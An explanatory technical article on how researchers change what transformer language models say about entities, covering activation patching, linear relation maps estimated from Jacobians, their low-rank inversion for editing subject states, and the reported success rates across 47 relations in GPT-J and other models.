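# Editing what language models say about entities with linear relation maps and relation vectors

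## Entities, relations and the places where a model can be edited

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. After "Miles Davis plays the", a competent model gives "trumpet" the highest probability. For some kinds of fact, a linear formula approximates how the model gets from the person to the instrument. Researchers can invert this formula to find a change to the model's internal state that makes it answer "guitar" instead. A related technique adds a vector to the internal state. The vector represents a kind of question, such as where a person was born, and is meant to make the model give the birthplace instead of the instrument.

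Work on such edits represents facts as triples of subject, relation and object, an old format in artificial intelligence. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses the running example (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). The triple (Carol Jantsch, plays the instrument, tuba) has the same relation but a different subject and object. One triple covers many wordings of a fact. A relation and an object together form an attribute, such as "plays the trumpet", which many subjects may share.

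### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The models in this research are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words or pieces of words: "Pietro Mennea" becomes Piet, ro, Men and nea in an example from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. It looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, the open six-billion-parameter model on which Hernandez and colleagues ran most of their experiments, has 28 of them. The vector at a given token after a given layer is a hidden state, and each layer changes it by addition:

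xᵢˡ = xᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + mᵢˡ

Here i is the token's position, l is the layer number, a is the output of the attention sublayer, and m is the output of the feedforward sublayer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). Only attention carries information between tokens, and it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones. The state at "Davis" can therefore include information from "Miles" but not from "plays the". The MLP processes each position separately, multiplying the vector by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function and multiplying the result by a second matrix.

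After the last layer, a decoder head converts the state at the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-J), and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because each layer only adds to a running sum, researchers can also apply the decoder head to an intermediate state and see which tokens score highest. This method, called the logit lens, is approximate, especially in early layers, but much of the evidence on factual recall depends on it.

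### How the subject state fills up

The subject state is the hidden state at the last token of the subject ("Davis" in the example). Later words cannot influence it, so a text that opens with "Miles Davis" produces the same subject state whether it continues with his instrument or his birthplace. If the model is to use this state for whichever continuation follows, the state must already contain information about both.

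Geva and colleagues tested this on about 1,200 factual queries each for GPT-J and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, all of which the model completed correctly. They applied the decoder head to the subject state and counted how many of its 50 top tokens appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the middle and upper layers, the share came close to 50 per cent. The best of a subject's raw token vectors averaged only 19.3 per cent in GPT-2 and 28.6 per cent in GPT-J, so the layers add much of this material. For the composer Ferruccio Busoni, GPT-J's top tokens included "music", "piano" and "composition". When the researchers zeroed the MLP outputs at this position over ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2, the share fell by about 88 per cent; zeroing attention instead reduced it by less than 30 per cent. A word from a subject's Wikipedia paragraphs is a loose stand-in for an attribute,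 but a gap of that size points clearly to the early MLPs as the main source. Researchers call this build-up enrichment.

To find where the relation enters, Geva and colleagues blocked the final token from attending to chosen positions, over windows of several layers. Blocking the words outside the subject, such as "plays the", cut the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking the subject tokens cut it by up to 60 per cent, and this effect peaked in later layers. The final position thus seems to collect the relation from the other words first and then extract the matching attribute from the subject state. In 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention output to the final position had the eventual answer as its top token. The same answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject state, so attention does more than pass along whatever is most prominent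 there.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which component extracts the answer. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave GPT-2 Medium a worked example about France and then asked for the capital of Poland. At the final position, the decoder head gave "Poland" after layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19, and they traced the switch to the MLP of layer 19. Geva and colleagues had also found MLPs producing the answer, in 31.3 per cent of queries. Both groups found that the model represents the entity first and applies the relation to it later, and this order matters more for editing than which component extracts the answer.

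### Three places to change the answer

The easiest way to get the model to complete the running prompt with "guitar" is to change the text. Hernandez and colleagues stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and let GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. The true object was the top prediction for only 2 per cent of 11,891 such prompts. This leaves the network unchanged, and the effect lasts as long as the false sentences stay in the text.

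Researchers can also edit a hidden state during a single run. They add a vector to the model's hidden state for a subject, such as "Miles Davis", after a chosen layer and let the run continue. Hernandez and colleagues used an edit of this sort to change GPT-J's continuation from "trumpet in his band" to "guitar live with his band". The edit affects only that run, so the model treats Davis as a trumpeter again when it runs without the vector.

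The remaining option is to edit the weights, the matrices fixed by training. A change there persists through all later runs and can affect any text that passes through the altered matrix. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), to store one new fact in one MLP matrix.

Changing a hidden state is closely related to activation patching, a technique for finding out what the parts of a network do. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting activations in one run with those saved from a run on another input. For example, we can run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its hidden states. We then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace the hidden state at a single position and layer with a saved one, and observe how far the output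 moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this across positions and layers shows where the model represents the difference between the two landmarks.

In the running example, the researcher could replace the Miles Davis state with the state of Cat Stevens, whom the model associates with the guitar. An edit inserts a calculated vector instead of the copied one used in patching, so the result of patching in a real guitarist's state is a natural upper limit on how well the edit could work.

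Patching also made the last subject token the usual target. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's token vectors in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), which lowered the probability of the correct object by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They then restored one hidden state at a time from a run without noise. Restoring the state at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Hernandez and colleagues read the subject state at that token because of this result and findings by Geva and colleagues.

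In activation patching, restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient for the answer, and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a state can meet one condition without the other. For example, if either of two components could produce the answer alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different metrics and corruption methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model. A patch at one position can also come too late, because later tokens may already have picked up information about the original subject in lower layers. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that this leakage weakens edits deep in the network. It is even harder to establish whether a successful patch reveals the model's own mechanism.

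### A new attribute or a different relation

A model might complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". An edit that changes the answer to "Paris" gives the Colosseum a false attribute, but one that changes it to "Italy" leaves the answer true, because the model has applied a different relation (country instead of city) to the same landmark.

Heimersheim and Nanda's example prompts vary the entity and the attribute separately. Patching between a prompt about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre changes the entity, while patching between a prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city and one that asks for its country changes which attribute the model recalls.

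Changing a fact about an entity and changing the relation are easy to confuse because both can be done by adding a vector to a hidden state to get another word. Further prompts can distinguish them. If an edit changes only Miles Davis's instrument to the guitar, "Miles Davis was born in" should still lead to Alton, Illinois, with the edit in place. A change of relation should instead carry over to other subjects. Merullo and colleagues took the MLP output that had turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and substituted it into a run on a nonsense text in which the model was about to repeat "China". "Beijing" became the top prediction. The vector had applied the capital-city relation to a different country, so it would not be useful for giving Poland a new capital.

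A relation map is the linear formula for one relation, and inverting it is a way to give an entity a new attribute. A relation vector is meant to change which relation the model applies.

### What counts as success

Papers on editing report several measures, and the word "success" covers more than one of them.

| Measure | Criterion | Miles Davis after an edit to "guitar" |
|---|---|---|
| First-token top-1 success | The first token of the new object has the highest probability in the whole vocabulary | "guitar" beats every other token |
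| Relative probability | The new object has a higher probability than the old one | "guitar" beats "trumpet" |
| Paraphrase success | The new object also wins after a reworded prompt | "The instrument of Miles Davis is the" leads to "guitar" |
| Specificity | Facts outside the edit keep their objects | Other trumpeters still play the trumpet |
| Fluency | Longer continuations do not become repetitive | The model goes on in ordinary sentences |

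Hernandez and colleagues use top-1 success, which requires the new answer to be the model's most probable one. Meng and colleagues' main score, the Efficacy Score, is much easier to satisfy because it only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. If an edit from "trumpet" to "guitar" leaves "guitar" at 4 per cent, "trumpet" at 3 and "piano" at 20, it succeeds by relative probability and fails by top-1. GPT-J has an Efficacy Score of 16.3 per cent without any edit on CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset of 21,919 deliberately false statements. Figures under the two criteria are therefore not directly comparable.

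Judging by the first token has its own weakness, because different objects can share one. In Hernandez and colleagues' relation between people and universities, the 69 objects have only 37 distinct first tokens in GPT-J, since so many names begin with "University of". An edit that produces the wrong university can therefore pass as correct. This problem does not arise for 26 of their 47 relations, in which every object has a unique first token.

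Measured specificity depends heavily on which other facts one checks. Meng and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning, which trains GPT-2 XL further on the new fact. Accuracy on a benchmark of unrelated facts hardly moved, from 24.2 per cent to 23.2. CounterFact checks neighbouring subjects, for which the old object is true, and the share of prompts on which that object remained more probable than the new one fell from 78.1 per cent to 40.4. Neighbouring subjects are a better test than unrelated facts, which are too forgiving, but they do not test the other attributes of the edited subject.

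Meng and colleagues measure fluency as the entropy of two- and three-word sequences in the generated text, −Σ f(k) log₂ f(k), where f(k) is the frequency of sequence k. Entropy drops when a model repeats words, as one edited model did when it produced "medicine medicine medicine", but it does not detect subtler damage. ROME and a constrained form of fine-tuning had almost identical entropies on GPT-2 XL (621.9 and 621.4), yet 15 volunteers tended to find the ROME text less fluent.

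### Relations as matrices and as offsets

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) represented concepts as vectors and relations as matrices, so applying a relation meant multiplying a vector by a matrix. If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced evenly around a circle, "+3" is a rotation by 108 degrees, which takes the vector for 4 to the vector for 7. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found a simpler pattern in the word vectors of a trained network. Each relation corresponds to a roughly constant offset, so "King − Man + Woman" lands very close to "Queen".

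Hernandez and colleagues define the relation map as R(s) = Ws + b, where s is the subject state, W is a matrix and b is an offset. They estimate W from the model's own derivatives instead of training it. The matrix can discard whatever distinguishes Miles Davis from other trumpeters and map them all to "trumpet", whereas an offset alone would move every subject by the same amount and preserve the differences between them.

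## Calculating an edit from an inverted relation map

To make a language model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, Hernandez and colleagues first estimate the relation map for "plays the instrument". They then invert the map to calculate the change in the subject state that would produce the output state for "guitar".

### Estimating W and b

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the subject state after some layer, and let o be the state at the final token after the last layer, which the decoder head turns into "trumpet". The attention and MLP layers in between amount to one complicated function, o = F(s, c), where c is the surrounding text. F is not linear. Close to any particular subject state s₀, however, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a linear formula:

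F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀

W is the Jacobian matrix of F at s₀. Its entry in row j and column k is the rate at which coordinate j of the output changes as coordinate k of the subject state changes. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, so W has more than 16 million entries (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025, *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*).

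An expansion around Miles Davis may not hold for Carol Jantsch, so Hernandez and colleagues calculate W and b at eight subjects of the same relation and average the results. The prompt for each subject begins with the other seven facts written out in full. For Miles Davis, these facts are about seven other musicians and their instruments. These few-shot examples make the model more likely to continue with an instrument than with, say, "blues".

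Averaging gives the right W and b if F(s, c) = Ws + b + ε(s), where the error ε and its derivative both average to zero across subjects. The correction to the slope described below suggests that this assumption about the model does not quite hold.

The researchers used eight examples because that was the most they could fit on one GPU with GPT-J. For most relations, the scores level off after about five examples. Rewording the prompt also makes little difference. Four templates for capital cities, including one phrased as a question, gave faithfulness between 84 and 87 per cent. The choice of examples matters more for some relations than for others, so the researchers report averages over 24 random draws.

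Linear regression on known pairs of subject and output states can also estimate W, but in GPT-J, regression on eight pairs was less faithful than the averaged Jacobian. Eight pairs supply only 32,768 output values, too few to determine the 16 million entries of W, whereas a single Jacobian contains the output's response to a change in every direction of the subject state.

The Jacobian map seems to do less well against methods that use more data. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on thousands of sentences to predict the model's answers about a sentence's language, tense, subjectivity or truth. The Jacobian map came close to the probe's performance only for truth. It took about 30 minutes per relation for one layer, while the probe took about 40 minutes for all layers. The two methods needed different prompts and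 had very different amounts of data, so the results don't isolate the effect of the method. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also reports that, for facts about entities, maps fitted to more examples per relation revealed linear structure that an earlier Jacobian estimate from a few examples had missed.

Christ and colleagues also trained their maps, after finding that Jacobians from eight examples predicted the correct object for only 41 per cent of subjects on average. (They scored their maps against the true object, while Hernandez and colleagues scored theirs against the model's own answer.) A failed Jacobian map is therefore poor evidence that a relation is nonlinear.

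For editing, though, the Jacobian has an advantage that a regression with a better fit may lack. Regression finds which subject states go together with which outputs, while the Jacobian gives the effect of a small change to the subject state when the rest of the prompt stays the same. An edit also changes the subject state and leaves the rest of the prompt alone, although the change is usually much larger.

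### Why the slope needs a multiplier

The averaged W underestimates how much the output changes. Hernandez and colleagues compared the actual distance between the outputs for two subjects with the distance that W predicts in the same direction. The actual distance was 2.5 times the predicted distance for athletes' sports, 3.1 times for the broader category an object belongs to, 4.2 times for capital cities and 4.3 times for the birthplaces that the model associates with first names.

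They connect the problem to layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size. The model normalizes the subject state before later layers use it, and normalizes the output before the decoder head. Doubling the length of the input therefore does not double the length of the output, and a derivative may have the right direction but the wrong magnitude. This explains why the magnitude is unreliable, but does not by itself explain the empirical finding that the estimate is too small.

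The remedy is to multiply the slope by a constant β greater than 1:

F(s, c) ≈ βWs + b

In GPT-J, the researchers tried values of β from 0 to 5 and chose 2.25, where faithfulness and edit success correlated most strongly across relations (0.84). Mean faithfulness was 17 per cent at β = 0, where the map gives the same answer for every subject. It rose to 43 per cent at β = 1 and 59 per cent at 2.25, then fell to 52 per cent at 5. The chosen value is a single compromise for the whole model. It is smaller than all four measured ratios, so it does not strictly restore the true slope.

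A rearrangement by Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, makes it clearer what β does. If the bias is recalculated to match the steeper slope, the map becomes

βWs + b = meanᵢ [F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

where the sᵢ are the example subjects and Jᵢ is the Jacobian at each. The average of F(sᵢ) is the same whichever subject one asks about. When β is too small, this shared part dominates and the map returns much the same object for every subject. A larger β gives more weight to whatever sets the new subject apart from the examples.

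The best value of β varies a good deal between studies. Rohweder and colleagues choose β separately for each relation, which they describe as the original protocol, although Hernandez and colleagues fix one value per model. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, also used GPT-J, but with a different set of relations, and found that 7 worked best. Valer and colleagues count this sensitivity to β among the method's weaknesses. It also affects editing, because β determines the length of the calculated step.

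### Solving for the step

Suppose the relation map holds exactly for two musicians. Miles Davis has subject state s and output o ("trumpet"), and Cat Stevens has subject state s′ and output o′ ("guitar"):

o = βWs + b

o′ = βWs′ + b

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes b, because both musicians share it:

o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

If W has an inverse, the change that takes one subject state to the other is

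Δs = s′ − s = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Hernandez and colleagues run the model once on each musician and record the output states, o for Davis and o′ for Cat Stevens. They multiply the difference, o′ − o, by the inverse of W and add the result to Davis's subject state. This gives an estimate of Cat Stevens's subject state based on his output state, without using his actual subject state.

The step that they actually apply is longer than the derived one. They leave out the factor 1/β and use

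Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

which points in the same direction but is β times as long, or 2.25 times in GPT-J. According to the relation map with β = 2.25, this step does not take the output to o′. It takes it to o + 2.25(o′ − o), well past the guitarist. The derivation would give this step only for β = 1, so the researchers measure faithfulness with one version of the map and edit with another.

Their reason is that, in practice, the edit needs a larger step to work well. This is somewhat surprising given the measured ratios, because if the model's output moves further than W predicts, a step shorter than W⁻¹(o′ − o) should be enough. The low-rank inverse described below may explain part of the discrepancy, since it shortens the step by discarding some of its components. Information about Miles Davis that leaks through later tokens could also counteract the edit.

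Top-1 success does not penalize overshooting, so an edit could push the output far beyond that of any real guitarist and still count as a success. The tuned step length therefore affects both how often edits succeed and whether their success is evidence that the map describes the model accurately.

Losing b also matters because, in some relations, the bias contributes much of what is specific to the relation. Rohweder and colleagues tested this in OLMo-3-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. With its own W and b, the map for capitals named 12 of them correctly. When the researchers kept b but replaced W with the one for largest cities, the map still named 12 capitals. With b alone, it named none. The map for largest cities named 12 correctly with its own W and b, but only 8 when its W was replaced with the one for capitals. In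 these maps, then, W mostly supplies information about the country, and much of the choice of which city to name comes from b.

An inverted-map edit uses W without b, so if the same division holds in GPT-J, the calculated step for a new capital may not be very specific to capitals. The edit may still succeed for a prompt containing "The capital of", because those words let the model apply the right relation to the edited state. This is an inference, since Rohweder and colleagues recombined maps only for decoding and did not invert them.

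### Keeping only the large singular values

An inverse of W exists in the mathematical sense only if W loses no information, and even then it may be useless in practice. The singular value decomposition shows why. It writes the matrix as

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the space of subject states, and the columns of U are perpendicular directions in the space of outputs. Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative singular values. W multiplies the input's component along each direction in V by the corresponding singular value, and the result is the output's component along the matching direction in U. If a singular value is near zero, changing the input along its direction in V hardly changes the output.

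Inverting W means dividing by the singular values instead of multiplying by them, so directions that barely affected the output receive the largest multipliers. This also amplifies any noise along those directions.

A two-dimensional example shows the size of the problem. Let W be the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.01, and let the subject state be s = (1, 1). We want to change the output by (2, 0.10), where the first entry is the real difference between two objects and the second is noise. The full inverse divides 2 by 2 and 0.10 by 0.01, which gives a step of (1, 10). The rank-one inverse keeps only the larger singular value and gives (1, 0).

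| Inverse | Step Δs | Edited state s + Δs | Output change according to W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | (1, 10) | (2, 11) | (2, 0.10) |
| Rank one | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |

The full inverse reproduces the requested change exactly, including the noise, but it moves the subject state ten times as far in the irrelevant direction as in the relevant one. W approximates the model only near ordinary subject states, so the calculation doesn't show how the real model responds to (2, 11). If the model were actually linear, the large move would be harmless because the output hardly depends on the second coordinate. The rank-one inverse misses 0.10 of the requested change but keeps the state close to where it started.

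For a matrix of GPT-J's size, the low-rank pseudo-inverse keeps the ρ largest singular values:

W† = Σᵢ (1/σᵢ) vᵢuᵢᵀ, for i = 1 to ρ

Here σᵢ is the i-th largest singular value, and vᵢ and uᵢ are the matching columns of V and U. Hernandez and colleagues replace W⁻¹ with W† in the formula for the edit. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same kind of inverse to compute attribute directions, which are reusable vectors for attributes such as "located in France".

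Truncation also keeps the edit from replacing the whole state. With an exact map, a full inverse and the derived step length, s + Δs would equal s′, so the edit would replace Miles Davis's state with Cat Stevens's, including everything in it about birthplace and nationality. The truncated step changes the state only along ρ directions. For the instrument relation, ρ is 198, less than 5 per cent of the 4,096 dimensions. Other attributes may also depend on those directions, so a low rank does not guarantee that the edit leaves them unchanged.

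### Choosing a layer and a rank

Each relation still needs a layer at which to read and change the subject state, and a rank ρ. Hernandez and colleagues search a grid of combinations and keep the one with the highest edit success.

As the rank rises from a low value, faithfulness and edit success both improve, because the truncated matrix was missing directions that matter. Beyond a rank of about 256, edit success declines while faithfulness stays level. The two-dimensional example has the same asymmetry. The full W maps (1, 1) to (2, 0.01), and its rank-one version maps it to (2, 0), which is nearly the same output. The small singular value hardly affects prediction, but when W is inverted, it multiplies noise along its direction by 100.

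The selected ranks in GPT-J range from 17, for the gender associated with a first name, to 243, for antonyms of adjectives. They are higher than the number of possible answers would suggest. The instrument relation has only six objects, and six fixed points can differ along at most five directions, yet its best edits used rank 198. The map's outputs differ even between two guitarists, so it has to represent more than the choice between six words, and the selected inverse clearly retains a good deal besides that choice.

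Choosing a layer involves a different compromise. In the earliest layers, the subject state may not yet contain the attribute that the edit is meant to change. In late layers, the relation map stops working for many relations. For athletes' sports, faithfulness in GPT-J holds up from layer 7 to layer 17 and then drops steeply. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the later layers stop representing the subject's attributes and instead prepare the next word, such as "plays" after "Lionel Messi". When they removed the relation words so that the sport directly followed the name, the late drop disappeared, which is consistent with this explanation.

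Edit success tends to start falling at earlier layers than faithfulness does. Oracle substitution, in which the researchers insert the state of a real subject that has the desired object, declines at similar depths. This suggests that information about the original subject leaks through later tokens, which is a problem for any late change at a single position. The best layers for editing are therefore quite early, between the raw token vectors and layer 11 of GPT-J's 28. The best layer is 9 for the instrument relation and 3 for capital cities.

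The best settings for predicting the model's answer are not always the best for changing it, and the choice of settings affects the measured correlation between faithfulness and edit success across relations. The correlation was 0.84 when the researchers chose layers and ranks for edit success, and 0.74 when they chose them for faithfulness.

### Relations that work without a bias

The original relational embeddings in Paccanaro and Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space* had no bias term. Xia and Kalita tested whether this simpler form would work for language models. They estimated W from Jacobians as before, using eight examples, and used Ws as the prediction. They took their relations from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 categories with 50 word pairs each.

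On 14 morphological relations, such as forming the plural of a noun, the bias-free map reached 90 per cent faithfulness in GPT-J, compared with 95 per cent for the map with a bias. On the other relations, it reached 40 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the map with a bias. The bias-free map also handled irregular forms, turning "child" into "children" and "woman" into "women".

Some of the morphological score may come from maps that merely repeat the stem, which can match the model's first token when a word and its derived form begin with the same token. For nouns ending in "-ness", the top prediction was the correct full form in 7 cases and only the stem in 35. The plural results are more convincing, with 42 correct forms and no bare stems.

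The contrast between kinds of relation also appeared in Llama-7B. On plurals across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the map without the bias scored 56 per cent and the full map scored 68. On the typical colours of things, the map without the bias scored 19 per cent and the full map scored 70, while adding the bias to the subject state without multiplying by W scored 45.

Dropping the bias b does not change the formula for the edit, because the derivation subtracts one output from another and b cancels. The same W, pair of outputs and rank therefore give the same edit with or without a bias. The bias would matter only when calculating a whole new subject state from o′ alone, which requires subtracting b first.

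The result affects how well faithfulness tests W, the part of the map that an edit uses. For plurals, W alone predicts most of the model's answers, which is direct evidence about the matrix to be inverted. For colours, most of the full map's faithfulness depends on a term that the edit discards, so the full map could score highly even if W is of little use for editing.

The step length is harder to choose without a bias. Because the decoder head normalizes its input, Ws and βWs produce the same ranking of words, as Rohweder and colleagues observe about their own bias-free readout. Faithfulness therefore cannot be used to choose β, even though inverting W and inverting βW give steps of different lengths. One would have to find the right length by trying edits. Xia and Kalita did not do this and instead cite the earlier correlation between faithfulness and edit success.

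## How often edits from inverted maps change the answer

In Hernandez and colleagues' main experiment, edits from inverted maps made GPT-J give the new object 81 per cent of the time, averaged over relations. Success varied greatly between relations. Changing a country's capital almost always worked, while changing a person's father worked just over a quarter of the time. A later experiment with attribute directions averaged 84 per cent for GPT-J and 78 per cent for Llama-2-7B, but it used an easier criterion and edited every layer instead of one.

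### The test on 47 relations

Hernandez and colleagues collected about 11,000 pairs of subjects and objects across 47 relations. Of these relations, 26 are factual, such as a company's chief executive, and 8 are commonsense, such as the colour of a fruit. Six are linguistic, such as the past tense of a verb, and 7 concern stereotypes, such as the gender that a model associates with an occupation. The relations differ greatly in size, with 994 pairs of people and their mothers but only 19 pairs of occupations and genders.

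The researchers tested only facts for which the model already gave the right object, about half of the dataset for GPT-J. If the model never connected a musician with the trumpet, it would be hard to tell what an edit from "trumpet" to "guitar" had achieved. This filter removed much more of some relations than of others. For example, GPT-J named the right mother for only about 183 of the 994 people.

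In each of 24 trials, the researchers estimated a relation map from eight randomly chosen examples and edited other subjects at a single layer. They took each new object from a second subject of the same relation and scored the edits by the top-1 criterion.

Mean faithfulness under the same settings was 59 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for edit success. The table shows how the two scores differ in seven of the relations. "Facts recalled" is the average number of facts that GPT-J got right without an edit.

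| Relation | Distinct objects | Facts recalled | Faithfulness (%) | Edit success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation and gender | 2 | 10 | 98 | 100 |
| Country and capital city | 24 | 16 | 88 | 99 |
| City and its country | 21 | 18 | 44 | 89 |
| Person and instrument | 6 | 238 | 59 | 76 |
| Company and chief executive | 287 | 90 | 6 | 31 |
| Person and father | 968 | 206 | 7 | 28 |
| Star and constellation | 31 | 276 | 41 | 27 |

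Edit success was at least 90 per cent for 24 of the 46 relations with published individual scores. It was below 50 per cent for six: fathers, mothers, chief executives, company headquarters, constellations and the evolutions of Pokémon. Several of these have hundreds of facts, but the average gives every relation equal weight, so a relation covering ten occupations counts as much as one covering 276 stars. Weighting the published scores by the number of facts recalled lowers the average from 81 to about 73 per cent.

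The researchers chose each relation's layer and rank for edit success, so the published scores reflect favourable settings. Edits to a new relation would probably succeed less often without such a search. Edit success for capital cities varied only from 92 to 94 per cent across the four prompt templates.

Fathers are also a difficult case because GPT-J can guess them from a surname. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, reports that GPT-J gives "Clint Eastwood" as the father of almost any invented person with the surname Eastwood. Some of the fathers that passed the filter may be such guesses, in which case the subject state may contain no separate representation of the father to edit.

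Results were similar overall for GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model. Edits tended to succeed for relations with faithful maps, and the correlation between faithfulness and edit success was 0.85 for GPT-2 XL and 0.83 for LLaMA-13B. To some extent, the same relations had faithful maps across models. The rank correlation with GPT-J's faithfulness scores was 0.85 for GPT-2 XL and 0.71 for LLaMA-13B.

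### Comparison with a real guitarist's state

Interpreting an edit success of 76 per cent for instruments requires knowing how well any change to a single state could do. Hernandez and colleagues used oracle substitution as their benchmark, which inserts Cat Stevens's actual subject state instead of an estimate of it.

For the relations plotted layer by layer, the edit's success rate closely followed the oracle's. This is good evidence that many of the failures come from changing only one state, and that a better estimate of W would not fix them.

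The edited state may not resemble the guitarist's even when success rates are equal, because many different vectors could lead to "guitar". The oracle is also an upper bound only for edits that try to reproduce a real subject's state. The lengthened step that Hernandez and colleagues use could in principle beat it by exaggerating the difference between guitarists and trumpeters.

An edit might also work without using the relation. Attention copies information from the subject's position to the end of the prompt, so a vector that simply contained the word "guitar" could reach the output. Hernandez and colleagues tested this with two baselines that write the answer into the subject position. One replaces the subject state with the final output state from the Cat Stevens prompt, which the decoder head turns into "guitar". The other replaces it with the decoder head's row for "guitar".

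Both baselines behaved differently from the inverted-map edit and from the oracle, so the edit does something other than place the answer where attention can read it, at least in the two forms tried here. But the baselines are imperfect controls because they put a vector from the end of the network into an early layer, where vectors normally have a different scale and content. They may fail because of this mismatch, and a better-adapted copy of the answer might succeed.

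### Why edits succeed more often than the map predicts

Edit success exceeds faithfulness in 44 of the 46 relations. The exceptions are constellations and comparative adjectives, where faithfulness is 98 per cent and edit success 94. This seems odd at first, because both scores depend on the same matrix.

Faithfulness is a harder test of that matrix than editing. The map must get from an unfamiliar subject state to the right word in place of every later layer of the model. In an edit, the researchers already have the output state for the new object, and the map only supplies the direction to move the subject state. The real model then processes the result, with the words "plays the" still in the prompt. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that a linear approximation can be good enough for an edit even where it does not fully capture the model's computation. Errors in the bias b can also reduce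 faithfulness, but they do not affect the edit, which does not use b.

The choice of settings widens the gap. For cities and their countries, edits worked best at layer 2, before GPT-J has had many layers to add information about the city. The map has little information to use at that point, which may be why its faithfulness is only 44 per cent. But an edit at layer 2 may make the state resemble that of another city, and the remaining layers can then fill in the country. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer for faithfulness instead, and their map for this relation reached 89 per cent in OLMo-3-7B. They also used a different model and chose β differently, so the layer may not account for the whole difference.

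This also helps explain why the two scores correlate less strongly when the settings are chosen for faithfulness (0.74) than for edit success (0.84). A map can stay faithful for several layers past the point where edits start to fail, so choosing the most faithful layer can put the edit too deep in the network, and this affects some relations more than others.

The correlation of 0.84 is partly a result of tuning β. At β = 1, it was 0.58. Changing β affected the faithfulness scores but not edit success. A relation with a faithful map is still clearly a better candidate for editing.

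### Why late edits fail

Suppose an edit changes the state at "Davis" after layer 15. By then, "plays" and "the" have also passed through 15 layers, and in each layer attention could have copied information to them from the unedited state at "Davis". The later the edit, the more information attention can already have copied. The edit does not remove these copies, so the last token can still get information about a trumpeter from them. The token "Miles" also keeps its original states throughout.

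Most of the extraction happens after the early layers, so an edit in a late layer may come after the model has already retrieved the subject's instrument. Hernandez and colleagues suspect this leakage, and it fits Geva and colleagues' finding that blocking attention to the subject does the most harm in later layers.

The oracle does not use W but declines at similar depths, so a bad estimate of W cannot be the only cause. This does not show that leakage is the other cause. If late states mostly prepare the next word, Cat Stevens's late state would contain little about guitars, and inserting it would fail even without leakage. Editing the subject at every layer prevents leakage, because later tokens then cannot read an unedited state at "Davis". Chanin and colleagues did this with their attribute directions.

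### Small answer sets and shared first tokens

Edits are easier when a relation has few possible answers. Four of the relations have only two objects each, such as "man" and "woman" for occupations, and their edit success is between 94 and 100 per cent. With only two objects, an edit might succeed merely by weakening the old answer. If the prompt still calls for one of the two words and the model no longer favours "man", it will probably give "woman".

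The number of objects explains only part of the variation. Edits succeeded in 99 per cent of cases for adjective superlatives, which have 79 distinct objects, and for capitals, which have 24. They succeeded in only 27 per cent of cases for constellations, which have 31. Instruments have only six objects but were harder to change than superlatives or capitals.

A very common answer causes a related problem, especially for faithfulness. In the relation between landmarks and continents, 74 per cent of the answers are Antarctica, so a map could match the model on most landmarks by always returning "Antarctica". Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) dropped this relation in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* because one answer was so common. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns more generally that faithfulness scores can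 be too high when the model and the map keep producing the same default word.

Shared first tokens can inflate both scores. Rohweder and colleagues found that 29 of the 69 universities in the dataset have names beginning with "University". If the old and new universities were drawn at random, both names would begin with that word in about 17 per cent of cases. An edit between two such universities would pass the first-token test even if it changed nothing, unless the researchers excluded the pair. This may account for some of the 91 per cent edit success for universities. The 968 fathers also share only 400 distinct first tokens in GPT-J, so even their score of 28 per cent is inflated.

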